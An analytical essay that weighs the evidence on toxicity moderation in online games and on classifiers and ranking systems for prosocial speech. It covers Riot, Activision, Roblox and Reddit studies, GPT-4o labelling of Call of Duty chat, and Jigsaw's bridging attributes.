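Riot's best-known results come from an article that Jeffrey Lin wrote for the technology site Re/code in July 2015. GamesIndustry.biz quotes him as saying that homophobia, sexism and racism had fallen to a combined 2 percent of all League of Legends games, and that verbal abuse had dropped by more than 40 percent. Lin also wrote that 91.6 percent of "negative players" never committed another offence after one penalty.

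Other accounts describe these figures differently. Scientific American, reprinting a *Nature* feature from March 2016, includes death threats and other extreme abuse in the 2 percent, and applies the 40 percent drop only to ranked matches, the most competitive kind. SiliconANGLE applies the 2 percent to "abusive behaviors" in general, which would be a much stronger claim because ordinary insults are more common than hate speech. None of these accounts gives the earlier rate of abuse, so we can't tell how much it improved.

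Even at a rate of 2 percent, someone who plays 35 matches has about an even chance of encountering extreme abuse at least once, if the risk is the same in every match. The *Nature* reporter saw a homophobic slur within a minute of trying to join a first match, typed with extra spaces, perhaps to get past the filter. One case is weak evidence about the overall rate, but if Riot used software to count abuse, it may have missed disguised slurs like this one. *Pattern Recognition AI Algorithm Fights Online Bullying* points out that the Tribunal could judge only text, so the votes behind Riot's system didn't cover spoken abuse either.

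Lin also reported that more players reformed as Riot's feedback improved. The two published versions disagree about the middle figure.

| Feedback to the penalised player | Reform rate in MIT Technology Review | Reform rate in Scientific American |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no detail | 50% | 50% |
| Evidence such as chat logs | 65% | 70% |
| Evidence, delivered within minutes | 92% | 92% |

MIT Technology Review defines a reformed player as one who avoids further penalties "for a period of time", and Scientific American specifies three months for the first figure. Riot therefore measured success by its own penalties, so a player who kept insulting people without getting caught counted as reformed.

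It is also unclear how long Riot tracked the players behind the 92 percent figure. Riot began testing its faster system on 19 May 2015, and SiliconANGLE covered Lin's article 51 days later, on 9 July. If the figure came from that system, Riot could not have followed anyone for three months, and "never" meant seven weeks at most. The figure may instead have included players penalised by Riot's earlier automatic systems.

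A larger problem is that Riot had no comparison group of similar players who didn't get reform cards. According to the trade site Game Developer, it sent the cards to all banned players. The reform rates seem to come from players in different periods, and Riot had also changed whom it penalised, from people with long records of reports to anyone whose conduct in a single match was bad enough.

Suppose that 50 percent of habitual offenders get another penalty within three months, compared with 5 percent of players who lose their temper once. A system that punishes only habitual offenders will have a reform rate of 50 percent. One that punishes 14 one-off offenders for every habitual one will have a reform rate of 92 percent, even if the penalties don't change anyone's behaviour.

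Riot's data suggest one-off offenders were common. Lin wrote that 87 percent of toxicity came from generally neutral or positive people having a bad day. Many of these players would probably have behaved well in their next matches without any penalty. Fast, specific feedback may still have helped, but the reform rates don't show how much it helped.

### The coloured tips

Riot had better evidence for a milder measure. In late 2012 it tested whether short tips shown before or during a match could improve behaviour. Its staff wrote 24 tips, some encouraging good conduct and some discouraging abuse, and showed them in three colours and at different times. They compared the resulting 216 combinations with a control condition without tips.

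According to Scientific American, a warning that teammates perform worse if harassed after a mistake reduced negative attitudes by 8.3 percent, verbal abuse by 6.2 percent and offensive language by 11 percent. The warning had a strong effect only when it was shown in red. A positive message about cooperation reduced offensive language by 6.2 percent and had smaller effects on the other measures.

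The control condition makes this experiment more convincing than the reform rates, but Riot released only a few of the results. With 216 combinations, about 11 would pass the usual 5 percent test of statistical significance by chance on any one measure, even if no tip worked. Riot had enough players for precise estimates but published no margins of error. The three measures share their names with categories in League of Legends' report menu, so Riot was probably counting reports instead of reading chat. Lin himself judged the improvements too small and short-lived to change the game's culture.

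### Activision's figures from 2026

Activision's latest figures, from its September 2026 progress report, compare voice chat in the first six months after the release of Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 with similar periods for Black Ops 6 and Warzone. GamerHeadlines' *Activision* (2026) lists the main results: about 40 percent fewer players exposed to harmful voice chat, about 50 percent fewer offenders and about 16 percent fewer repeat offenders. Activision credits earlier detection and more effective moderation.

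The 40 percent figure refers to players exposed, not insults, so someone who heard one insult presumably counts the same as someone who heard twenty. It also depends on what Activision's systems recognised as harmful, so a change in the detection software between the two games could raise or lower it. Neither GamerHeadlines nor Kicevski (2026), in *Call of Duty Reports About 40% Less Harmful Voice Chat Exposure*, says whether Activision adjusted for the number of people playing or using voice chat.

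The periods also cover different games, which may have attracted different players. Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) announced that Black Ops 7 would launch with a setting that lets players control public voice and text chat, invites and friend requests in one place. If more players used it to shut out strangers, exposure to toxicity would have fallen even if no one behaved better. Activision was also about to extend voice moderation to Australia, New Zealand and the Italian language. That should have increased the number of offenders it detected, so the real improvement could be larger than reported.

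If Activision's figures for offenders and repeat offenders both count people, the share of offenders who were repeat offenders grew by about two-thirds, whatever the starting numbers were. For example, if there had been 1,000 offenders in the earlier period, 200 of them repeat offenders, there would now be 500 offenders and 168 repeat offenders, and the share would have risen from 20 to about 34 percent. One possible explanation is that casual offenders stopped while a persistent group carried on.

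Activision's earlier reports use other baselines. The 2025 report puts the fall in repeat offence rates since December 2024 at more than 43 percent in Black Ops 6 and 38 percent in Warzone. According to the games site Gameranx, Activision had previously announced a 50 percent reduction in exposure since the launch of Modern Warfare III, and 8 percent fewer repeat offenders. The 50 and 40 percent reductions can't be combined into a total fall of 70 percent, because they cover different games and periods. The rules also changed, as Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024) announced new wording for the Code of Conduct along with early findings from voice moderation.

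The 2025 report also counts more than 8 million warnings and 8.3 million penalties since the launch of Black Ops 6, and says that Activision was taking more than twice as many actions as two years earlier. Activision presents this growth as progress in moderation, but someone who saw only the number of penalties might conclude that behaviour had become twice as bad.

### Experiments with penalties

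Comparing similar offenders who receive different penalties avoids many of these problems. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) describes two experiments on Roblox, a platform where people build and play games. Leavitt and Daly worked for Roblox. For 26 days in July and August 2024, the platform randomly assigned offenders aged 13 or over to a shorter or longer suspension. The first experiment covered 511,304 people who had committed their first violation in a month, and the second covered 262,745 people who had committed their second.

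| | First violation: 1 day instead of 1 hour | Second violation: 3 days instead of 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffence rate with the shorter suspension | 27% | 47% |
| Relative change with the longer suspension | −6.7% | −8.1% |
| Relative change 14 days after the start | −5.7% | −7.2% |
| Relative change 21 days after the start | −3.1% | −4.6% |

The longer suspension prevented about 18 people in every 1,000 from reoffending during the first experiment, and about 38 in the second. Roblox, like Riot, measured reoffending by its own enforcement, but both of Roblox's groups faced the same enforcement at the same time. In the first experiment, other users also filed 4.6 percent fewer reports against people given the longer suspension.

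Part of the benefit was only a delay. The rates at 14 and 21 days include everyone who had reoffended by then, even during the suspension, and the gap between the groups shrank over time. Some people with longer suspensions evidently offended later instead of stopping. Many offended while still suspended. In the period after the shorter suspension had ended but before the longer one had, the longer suspension cut reoffending by only 33 percent in the first experiment and 26 percent in the second. A suspension that kept people out would have cut it by 100 percent, so Gleason and colleagues infer that offenders were switching to other accounts. They could detect this because they had grouped accounts that seemed to belong to the same person. A company that tracks each account separately would count those offenders as reformed.

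Longer suspensions worked best on first-time offenders. In the first experiment, they reduced reoffending by 12.6 percent among people with no earlier violations, but by only 4.4 percent among those with five or more. This fits a pattern that Activision's figures may show, in which casual offenders stop and persistent ones remain. The total time spent on Roblox didn't change significantly overall in either experiment, though it fell by 5.1 percent among first-time offenders.

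The experiments compared longer suspensions with shorter ones, so they don't show how well either works compared with no penalty. They also covered many kinds of violation, not just abusive speech. Because every case began with a user's report, the experiments don't show whether automatic detection makes penalties more effective.

*Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (Kocielnik, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied moderation of cheating and of offensive usernames, text chat and voice chat in Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II. It was a quasi-experiment, which compares similar groups in existing data instead of assigning penalties at random. Moderation reduced disruptive behaviour, and its effect varied with the speed and severity of the punishment. Moderation also discouraged disruptive players from playing, but a player who leaves hasn't learned to behave better and may be just as abusive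 in another game.

Research outside games also finds real but uneven effects. Gleason and colleagues cite an experiment on Twitter in which warning users about the consequences of their behaviour reduced their hateful language a week later. On Facebook, deleting comments reduced later rule-breaking, but hiding them had no effect. When Reddit closed about 2,000 communities in 2020, another study they cite found that 15.6 percent of the participants left the site. Of those who stayed, 6.6 percent became less toxic and 5 percent became more toxic. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) likewise found that the closures reduced toxicity only to a limited extent and that some users became much more toxic, a backlash that an average can hide.

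### Does abuse make players leave?

Even a small reduction in abuse could be valuable if abuse spreads or drives players away. Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2025) estimated both effects in *How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary*, using 56 million records from Modern Warfare III, each covering one player in one match. Activision supplied the data and employed one of the researchers.

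A frustrating match might make everyone swear and also make them want to stop playing, so comparing players who heard abuse with those who didn't would be misleading. Morrier and colleagues therefore looked at how often the other players in a match had used toxic speech in earlier matches with different people. Suppose a player meets an opponent with a history of abuse on Monday and one without on Tuesday. If the player regularly takes longer to return after matches like Monday's, the abuse is a likely cause, because nothing in Monday's match could have affected the opponent's history.

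This is called an instrumental variable method. In its simplest form, the estimate is

effect of exposure = change in the outcome / change in exposure,

where both changes are those that go with the other players' histories. The table shows the estimated effect of hearing toxic speech from one other player. A party is a group of players who chose to play together.

| Source of the toxic speech | Extra hours before next match, after a win | Extra hours before next match, after a loss | Rise in chance of using toxic speech, win | Rise in chance of using toxic speech, loss |
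|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 24 | 61 | 5 points | 14 points |
| Any teammate | 17 | 16 | 8 points | 9 points |
| Teammate outside the party | 23 | 18 | 2 points | 2 points |
| Teammate in the party | no significant effect | no significant effect | 60 points | 69 points |

These effects are very large compared with the averages. Players typically started their next match about four hours after the last one, and fewer than 0.1 percent used toxic speech in a given match. The delay counts all time away from the game, so skipping a few evenings can add many hours, but 61 extra hours is still a surprisingly strong reaction to one abusive opponent.

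The method may exaggerate the effect of toxic speech. The published estimates imply that a losing player whose opponent had used toxic speech in every earlier match would return about half an hour later than one whose opponent had never used it. The opponent's history would also raise the recorded chance of exposure by 0.8 percentage points. Dividing half an hour by 0.008 gives an estimated delay of roughly 60 hours from exposure, but this attributes the whole half hour to speech that ToxMod flagged. If people with a record of abuse also cheat, or say unpleasant things that ToxMod doesn't flag, some of the delay has another cause.

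Missing data could inflate the estimates further. Technical problems left no record of who heard 34.6 percent of the toxic speech. The method divides by a measure of exposure, and the missing records make that measure too small. If the gaps are random, the estimated effects are about 50 percent too large. Morrier and colleagues thought instead that the gaps might slightly weaken their results.

The direction of the effects is more credible than their size, at least for strangers. People choose their friends, and someone in the mood for trash talk may choose to play with a friend who enjoys it. That could explain part of the very large effect within parties. It could also explain why toxic speech there didn't significantly delay the next match, since it may often have been banter.

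There is other evidence that abuse spreads. Qian, Angst and Son (2025), in *GG or Rage Quit?*, followed 1,358 Dota 2 players and found that toxicity from both teammates and opponents carried over into the players' own behaviour in later matches. Stopping one abusive player early might therefore prevent some abuse by others. The Roblox experiments didn't measure this benefit because they followed only the offenders.

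Players who take a longer break may still return, and Morrier and colleagues say there is little evidence about long-term effects. *The Toxicity Tax* (Kowert, 2026) surveyed 1,945 adults who play online games in the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, China, Japan and South Korea. Forty-five percent said they had permanently left a match or a game because of how another player treated them. Sixty percent had avoided a game or platform because of its community's reputation, and 66 percent had turned off voice chat because of toxic interactions.

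The last figure combines players who quit one match with players who gave up a game entirely, and the second group matters far more to a studio. The answers also depend on people's memories and their own explanations for what they did. The survey was only in English, so its respondents in China, Japan and South Korea were probably not typical of players there. It may also understate the problem, since it included only active players and so missed anyone whom abuse had driven out of online games. Kowert says the findings don't prove causation.

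The survey affects how we should read Activision's results, although it wasn't designed to test moderation. If two-thirds of players have turned off voice chat at some point because of abuse, the number exposed to abuse could easily change because more or fewer players are turning it off. Studios should therefore report exposure per hour of voice chat that players hear, along with the share of players who have switched it off.

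### What the evidence supports

The Roblox experiments are good evidence that penalties make some offenders behave better for at least a few weeks, with the strongest effect on people with no record. Removing abuse probably also makes matches more pleasant and keeps some players from taking a break. The evidence doesn't establish that automated moderation caused the 40 percent improvements that Riot and Activision announced, or that 92 percent of offenders reformed because of it.

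A studio could test the larger claim without deliberately exposing anyone to extra abuse. Moderation usually reaches new regions and languages in stages, as it did in Call of Duty, so the studio could choose the order at random and run the detector silently everywhere for a month beforehand. It could then compare regions with moderation to those still waiting for it, using a random sample of chat labelled by people who didn't know which region it came from. The labels would show whether players had become less abusive or just better at avoiding the detector.

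## Can a classifier recognise prosocial speech in game chat?

Penalties can only discourage bad conduct. To encourage good conduct, a studio first has to find it, as others have tried to do with online comments. Li and colleagues and Kocielnik and colleagues built classifiers that look for prosocial speech in Call of Duty's text chat, and both do much better than chance. However, their tests left out some of the hardest chat, and Kocielnik and colleagues partly graded a language model against its own answers. The published figures therefore probably overstate how well either classifier would work in a live game.

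### Finding examples to label

Toxicity researchers can use player reports as a rough guide to where abuse occurs. Li and colleagues had no such guide to helpful chat, so they used a program called BERTopic to sort the messages by subject. BERTopic turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together. It then groups nearby messages into clusters and picks out the words that best represent each one. One cluster centred on "invite", "join" and "play".

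Experts at Activision also listed five kinds of prosocial behaviour that they expected to find:

- sportsmanship, such as respect for other players
- sharing loot, resources or rides
- good communication, such as pointing out enemies or helping novices
- reciprocity, such as reviving a teammate who revived you
- community building, such as inviting people to play again or landing near teammates

Only some of these matched the clusters. Li and colleagues focused on community building, which was the most prominent in the data and interested the experts most. They collected chats containing any of 20 keywords, including "invite", "together", "drop" and "respawn".

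Many of the keywords are ordinary game vocabulary. One player typed "its a game, you respawn" while calling the opponents pathetic, and the annotators labelled that chat not prosocial. Such examples make the test harder because a classifier can't succeed just by spotting the keyword. But the keyword search would miss a player who typed only "nice shot" and "thanks for the revive". The minimum length would also exclude that player, since about three-quarters of players typed ten words or fewer in a match.

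The labels also had no category for neutral chat such as "brb, door". "Prosocial" meant intended to benefit another player, "unclear" meant ambiguous or a mixture of prosocial and toxic, and "not-prosocial" meant toxic with an intent to offend. The annotators must have put neutral chat somewhere, but these definitions turned the task largely into separating friendly chat from hostile or ambiguous chat. Telling friendly chat from neutral chat could be harder.

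This may explain why toxicity classifiers did fairly well. When Li and colleagues treated a low score from one of them as a sign of prosocial speech, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.73, though it had not been trained on any prosocial labels. The open-source classifier Detoxify, used the same way, reached 0.67.

### Learning from 192 examples

Li and colleagues trained their own classifier on only a fifth of the 960 labelled chats (about 192), which they call anchors. They tested it on the rest, then repeated the process with two other random splits and averaged the results.

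The first of two training steps adapts the embeddings to the language of the game. For each keyword, the researchers drew ten prosocial anchors and ten others, which gave 90 pairs with matching labels and 100 pairs with different ones. They trained the embedding model to move chats in a pair closer together if their labels matched and further apart if they didn't. Because both chats in a pair come from the same keyword's group, the model has to learn from the rest of the text.

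The second step compares each chat with every anchor, using a method called attention. The model calculates a match score *m*ᵢ between the chat and anchor *i*, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*m*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*m*ⱼ).

If there were only three anchors, with match scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 67, 24 and 9 percent. The model blends the anchors' embeddings in these proportions, and a final layer turns the blend into a prosociality score. Li and colleagues call the model self-anchored because the anchors are first used as training examples and then as reference points for every new chat.

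| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Toxicity model in reverse, no prosocial labels | 0.726 |
| Average similarity to the nearest anchors | 0.751 |
| The same toxicity model, trained on the anchors | 0.775 |
| Self-anchored model without attention | 0.757 |
| Self-anchored model | 0.836 |

The advertised 7.9 percent gain is relative. The AUC rose by 0.061, which is 7.9 percent of the best rival's 0.775.

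That is a real improvement, though the margin may be slightly overstated. Li and colleagues tried several versions of their model and reported the best ones, but they divided the data only into anchors and test chats, with no separate set for choosing between versions. They also ran most of the larger rival models on default settings.

More labels might help as much as a better model. A slightly different version of the self-anchored model had an AUC of 0.69 with about 96 anchors, 0.79 with 144 and 0.83 with 192. The result with 144 anchors varied a lot between splits, but the AUC was still rising at 192, the most anchors available.

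The chats the model misclassified included a sarcastic one ("super helpful, not"), a complaint that "the play again button broke", and one in which a player typed "gg. EZ noobs", then apologised and suggested another match. People had labelled 57 to 71 percent of its false positives unclear, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that these cases are ambiguous.

That is only a partial excuse, because "unclear" included sarcasm and mixtures of help and abuse, which a studio wouldn't want to reward. The published ranges imply that the model classified roughly 30 to 60 percent of the unclear chats as prosocial, but only about 11 to 24 percent of the clearly hostile ones. It can usually recognise open hostility, but a player who mixes kindness with insults has a good chance of being classified as prosocial.

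### "Nice kill" and the word "prosocial"

Kocielnik and colleagues started with the same 960 chats but used OpenAI's GPT models to label them. They compared 66 combinations of model and prompt. The prompts differed in whether they included a definition, gave the model a role such as moderator or veteran player, or showed it labelled examples. To choose the examples, a program searched 200 labelled chats for those most similar to the chat being labelled.

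The best combination used GPT-4o with the definition, 16 examples of each class and no assigned role. It reached an AUC of 0.85 and a precision of 0.93. Including a definition raised the average AUC from 0.75 to 0.79, while asking the model to act as a moderator or community manager made performance worse.

The names of the labels mattered even more. The AUC was 0.72 when the labels in the prompt were "PROSOCIAL" and "NOT-PROSOCIAL", and 0.81 when they were the meaningless "LABEL-1" and "LABEL-2".

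Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the word "prosocial" brings in associations from outside the game. Without guidance about the game, GPT-4o also treated "nice kill" as toxic or not prosocial, although it is ordinary praise in a shooter. A neutral name such as "LABEL-1" makes the model rely more on the definition and examples it is given. Without them, the neutral name presumably loses its advantage, because it gives no indication of what the label means.

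The researchers tested only this one word, on one game's chat and with models that are now old, so the gap could be smaller or larger elsewhere. But the gap means two studios could use the same model and definition and still get noticeably different classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues' complaint that people don't keep track of their prompts applies to label names too.

### Six versions of the definition

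Next, experts at Activision, including two keen players, read the chats on which GPT-4o and the human labels disagreed. They either corrected the label or approved a change to the definition that GPT-4o had proposed. The process ended when disagreement was below 10 percent and precision was above 95 percent.

| Version | Main change | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original definition, based on intention | 218 | 25.4% |
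| 2 | Based on outcome, with examples from the game | 177 | 22.4% |
| 3 | Excludes bare requests for help and pointing out teammates' faults | 163 | 19.3% |
| 4 | Excludes threats to abandon the team and toxicity towards it | 124 | 14.7% |
| 5 | Clearer wording | 118 | 12.8% |
| 6 | Excludes prolonged begging and excessive complaints | 93 | 9.7% |

The original definition, taken from Li and colleagues, covered behaviour "intended to result in a benefit to another player". The second definition covered anything that "benefits other players or the community by fostering a positive gaming environment". Under the second, calling out an enemy's position for purely selfish reasons still counts as prosocial, because the team benefits. Annotators therefore have to infer a benefit instead of a motive.

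This was the biggest rewrite, but it lowered disagreement by only 3 percentage points, and some of that may have come from the examples added at the same time. The four smaller revisions that followed lowered it by almost 13 points, mostly by stating what doesn't count. For instance, the third version excludes "only requesting help and support without offering any".

The final definition leaves some hard cases. It excludes toxicity towards a player's own team but doesn't mention opponents, so someone who helps teammates and insults the other side may still qualify. It also counts encouraging others to report disruptive behaviour as helping the community. In League of Legends, Kwak and Blackburn found that calls to report a teammate were typical of players accused of abuse. "Report our sniper, he's throwing" could be a legitimate call to report disruptive behaviour or an attack on a teammate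 who is playing badly, and the definition supports both readings.

The fall in disagreement is also somewhat smaller than it looks. The counts and percentages imply that the number of chats compared varied from about 790 to 960. If all 960 had been compared each time, the rate would have fallen from 22.7 to 9.7 percent.

The experts changed only about 6 percent of the labels over the whole process, too few to explain more than half of the improvement. The rest must have come from GPT-4o changing its answers as the definition became clearer. A more serious problem is that the researchers tested each version of the definition on the same 960 chats they had used to refine it, so it may work less well on new chats. The experts also had no reason to look at chats that GPT-4o and the original annotators had both got wrong.

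### Passing uncertain chats to GPT-4o

GPT-4o labelled 10,000 chats from Call of Duty: Warzone 2.0 using the sixth definition. Because it took about two seconds per chat, Kocielnik and colleagues trained faster models on its labels. They then tested all the models against a version of GPT-4o's labels that annotators had partly corrected.

| Model | AUC | Precision | Recall | Time for 2,000 chats |
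|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 3 seconds |
| SetFit | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 1 second |
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 | about 3 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 | more than an hour |

The researchers combined the support vector machine with GPT-4o in a method called selective routing. The support vector machine scores every chat, classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to GPT-4o. This works only if the scores reliably indicate uncertainty, so they chose the support vector machine for its calibration, which was better than BERT's. SetFit, which adapts sentence embeddings, was more accurate than the support vector machine and, by the published timings, faster. The researchers didn't report SetFit's calibration, so it might have been a better choice.

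A chat with score *s* goes to GPT-4o if

*m* − *t* ≤ *s* ≤ *m* + *t*,

where the operator chooses the midpoint *m* and the tolerance *t*. With a midpoint of 0.7 and a tolerance of 0.3, GPT-4o receives every chat that scores from 0.4 to 1. Imagine three players whose chats score 0.15, 0.55 and 0.92. The support vector machine rejects the first chat immediately. GPT-4o decides the other two, even though the cheap model was confident about the third.

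With these settings, the cheap model can reject a chat on its own but can't approve one, assuming it would normally approve scores above 0.5. A chat counts as prosocial only if both models approve it, which raises precision and lowers recall. A midpoint of 0.3 lowers precision and raises recall, because the cheap model then approves high-scoring chats on its own and GPT-4o approves some of the low-scoring ones.

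The published percentages for routing are all consistent with a test set containing 158 prosocial chats, so we can convert them back into numbers of chats.

| System | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine alone | 124 | 61 | 34 |
| 40% sent to GPT-4o, midpoint 0.7 | 116 | 14 | 42 |
| 40% sent to GPT-4o, midpoint 0.3 | 141 | 54 | 17 |
| GPT-4o alone | 127 | 19 | 31 |

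At a midpoint of 0.7, precision is 0.89 (116 of 130) and recall is 0.73 (116 of 158). Processing 1,000 chats one at a time takes about 13 minutes, compared with 33 for GPT-4o alone. An operator who gives out rewards might well prefer this setting, because it leads to far fewer mistaken rewards than the cheap model.

Kocielnik and colleagues emphasise that routing achieved higher precision than GPT-4o alone, 0.89 against 0.87. But the difference amounts to five fewer wrong flags, and the routed system also found 11 fewer prosocial chats. A stricter threshold might have given GPT-4o the same trade-off. The claimed saving of nearly 70 percent is also slightly optimistic. Sending 30 percent of chats to GPT-4o does cut the time by 70 percent, but precision is then 0.86, lower than GPT-4o's own. The results are good evidence that the routed system is cheaper than GPT-4o and about as precise, but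 misses more prosocial chats.

### What the tests left out

GPT-4o had an advantage in these comparisons because it wrote the initial labels. Annotators reviewed its labels only where the models disagreed, so if every model labelled a sarcastic "good job" as praise, the mistake went uncorrected. The cheap models were trained on GPT-4o's labels, so they were especially likely to share its mistakes. A random sample labelled by people who hadn't seen any model's answers would have been a fairer test.

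Li and colleagues discarded chats that the game's filter had censored, so their error rates cover few players who swear while helping a teammate or who add "let's play again" to a string of slurs. If the filter also catches friendly uses of a word, the training data lacks friendly speech from people who use such words among themselves. Kocielnik and colleagues mention filtering the later Warzone chats only for length and spam, so those chats may be more realistic.

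Both classifiers give one label to everything a player types in a match. Kwak and Blackburn found that accused League of Legends players started out much like everyone else and turned hostile later. Such a player could type "good luck" and "thanks" at the start and abuse a teammate at the end, and a single label would hide the change. A studio also can't use that label to identify which message to praise.

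The classifiers also don't take other players' messages as input. "Thanks a lot" can be sincere after a teammate revives someone and sarcastic after a teammate crashes the car. In *Context-Aware Toxicity Detection in Game Chat*, Schurger-Foy, Kocielnik and colleagues (2026) added markers for players and teams to a language model and adapted it to chat from Dota 2 and Call of Duty with only about 100 labelled matches. The model consistently detected toxicity better than strong alternatives. Information about players and teams might also improve prosocial classifiers, since whether a message helps someone depends on who receives it, but the experiment didn't test that.

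The results may not hold for chat where prosocial speech is rarer. If 27 percent of the chats in the routing test were prosocial, as in the full set of 10,000, the system with a midpoint of 0.7 wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the rest as prosocial. If only 5 percent were prosocial and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 89 to about 54 percent.

The second paper also isn't an independent check on the first. Several researchers worked on both, and both relied on the same 960 chats, 94 percent of them entirely in English. The newer chats came from another Call of Duty game. Activision funded the first study and employed researchers on both. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest testing their method in a cooperative game or in stream chat, where players and viewers talk differently.

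Finally, no player has seen the results. Kocielnik and colleagues call their system "deployed" in one place, but they write in their ethics statement that they used none of its automated output in production and showed none to players. We therefore can't learn from the papers whether recognising good behaviour produces more of it.

Call of Duty's November 2025 progress report mentions the research with Caltech but no prosocial classifier or reward. It announces a more prominent "Thanks" button for Warzone, which automatically posts a line such as "Thanks for the revive" in team chat. A classifier would score that line as prosocial even though the player only pressed a button, so researchers would have to separate these messages from typed ones before comparing chat from before and after the change.

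### Prosocial speech in voice chat

Modulate has since used a related system, its voice moderation software ToxMod, to look for prosocial speech in live voice chat. The company's *Prosocial Voice in Call of Duty®: Warzone™* covers North American matches from December 2025 to February 2026. Its categories follow Activision's definition and include compliments, callouts that help teammates coordinate, and attempts to discourage abuse, such as "don't do that, that's not cool".

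ToxMod found prosocial speech from about 5.5 percent of players, and about 22 percent heard some during the two months. It detected prosocial speech in only 2.5 percent of matches, which is surprisingly low because Modulate's examples include common phrases like "gg nice nice" and "coming up behind you", and a Warzone match has dozens of players. Either few players talk, the software analysed only part of the audio, or it missed a lot. Modulate doesn't publish its precision or recall, so we can't tell which.

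Modulate also reports that 77 percent of prosocial speakers played another match in the same session, compared with 71 percent of players who heard such speech. It presents this as a correlation. People who plan to keep playing may talk more, and the figures don't include players who heard no prosocial speech, the group a studio would need for comparison. Modulate reported only group totals and did not evaluate individual players, so its study doesn't show whether the software could fairly decide who deserves a reward.

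## What happens when comments are ranked by constructive qualities?

A comment site can use prosocial scores to show the highest-scoring comments first, without rewarding anyone. Researchers have tried this on Reddit conversations, mock-ups of newspaper comment sections and live social media feeds. In the mock-ups, readers had a higher opinion of a political discussion when constructive comments came first. The effects on live feeds were much smaller.

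### Predicting a good conversation from its first comment

A new comment has few votes or replies, so a site that wants to promote good conversations early has to predict them. Bao and colleagues tried this with 26 million Reddit conversations from 2017. They took eight kinds of prosocial outcome from social psychology and looked for signs of each in the replies.

| Outcome | How the researchers detected it |
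|---|---|
| Information sharing | A classifier trained on replies in question-and-answer communities, and counts of links |
| Gratitude | A list of phrases such as "thank you" and "bless your soul" |
| Esteem enhancement | Politeness, Reddit's score for the replies, and compliments ("you are" or "your" followed by strongly positive words) |
| Social support | A model trained on people's ratings of how supportive messages were |
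| Social cohesion | Length and depth of the conversation, laughter such as "haha", first-person pronouns, and replies that mirror the first comment's wording |
| Fundraising and donating | Links to charity and crowdfunding sites |
| Mentoring | A classifier trained on replies in advice communities |
| Absence of antisocial behaviour | Perspective's toxicity scores |

Some of these detectors are crude. "Lol" counts as a sign of cohesion even if the writer is laughing at someone, and a link to a Kickstarter product counts as a donation. The politeness and supportiveness models are more elaborate, but their scores had almost no relation to which conversations people judged more prosocial.

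Bao and colleagues then used principal component analysis to combine the measures into one score that captures as much of their variation as possible. This score had a correlation of 0.63 with people's judgements, barely better than counting links to educational sites. Most of the measures are counts, which tend to rise with the number of replies, so the score probably depends heavily on how long a conversation is.

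The researchers trained models to predict this score from the original post, the first comment and details such as the community and the time of day. The best model explained 27 percent of the variation in the score. Predictions were less accurate in r/PoliticalDiscussion, where a site might want them most, than in lighthearted communities such as r/aww.

Ranking requires choosing between comments, so Bao and colleagues also tested whether a model could tell which of two first comments on the same post would lead to the more prosocial conversation. Their best model was right 57.8 percent of the time, and people were right 56.3 percent of the time. The reported 24 percent improvement over people compares their margins above the 50 percent expected from guessing (7.8 points against 6.3). The test set contained roughly 340 pairs, so the model's lead is about five pairs and could easily be due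 to chance. A site that used the model would still rank the wrong comment first in about 42 percent of such pairs.

### Jigsaw's bridging attributes

Jigsaw's bridging attributes take a simpler approach, scoring the comment itself instead of predicting what follows it. The name reflects the hope that comments with these attributes help people talk across political and social divides.

Jigsaw had defined toxicity by what makes people leave a discussion, which doesn't identify the comments worth reading. In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity*, Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), who worked at Jigsaw, give two more reasons for going beyond toxicity. People were less satisfied with online speech even though platforms were removing or demoting more hateful content than ever, and likes are only a crude guide to what people value. Language models made it affordable to score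 comments for constructive qualities. According to the research site beSpacific, older systems needed millions of labelled examples to detect even simple forms of toxicity, while newer models could recognise subtler qualities at much lower cost.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), who later tested the attributes in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, list seven positive ones.

| Attribute | What the comment does | AUC |
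|---|---|---|
| Affinity | Refers to interests, motives or views that the author shares with others | 0.86 |
| Compassion | Shows concern, empathy or support for other people's feelings | 0.91 |
| Curiosity | Asks questions to understand a person or idea better | 0.87 |
| Nuance | Includes several points of view to give a fuller picture | 0.88 |
| Personal story | Supports its point with a personal experience | 0.95 |
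| Reasoning | Makes specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect or provocation | 0.87 |
| Respect | Shows appreciation or deference, or acknowledges the validity of another person | 0.96 |

Three to ten crowd workers tagged each training comment, and the comment's label for each quality was the share of workers who saw that quality in it. Jigsaw had labelled comments for toxicity in the same way, though usually with at least ten workers. With only three workers, the label can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so one careless answer can change it by a third. Jigsaw then trained a version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, to predict the labels.

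People often disagreed about these qualities. Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator in the Loop*, describe two pilot studies of possible attributes, each with 40 crowd workers. In the first, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.09 to 0.25. Clearer definitions raised the range to 0.12–0.43, but even the highest score was slightly below the 0.45 for personal attacks in the Wikipedia study. The researchers then hired a small group of annotators in the United States for ten weeks, worked on the definitions with them during training, and met them weekly to discuss difficult comments. The group labelled 11,973 news comments for six qualities, four of them positive. The labels are public, so other developers can use them after Perspective closes.

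The qualities were also rare, so the researchers used an existing model to pick out comments likely to have them. This made the labelling affordable, but constructive comments that the model missed were less likely to be included.

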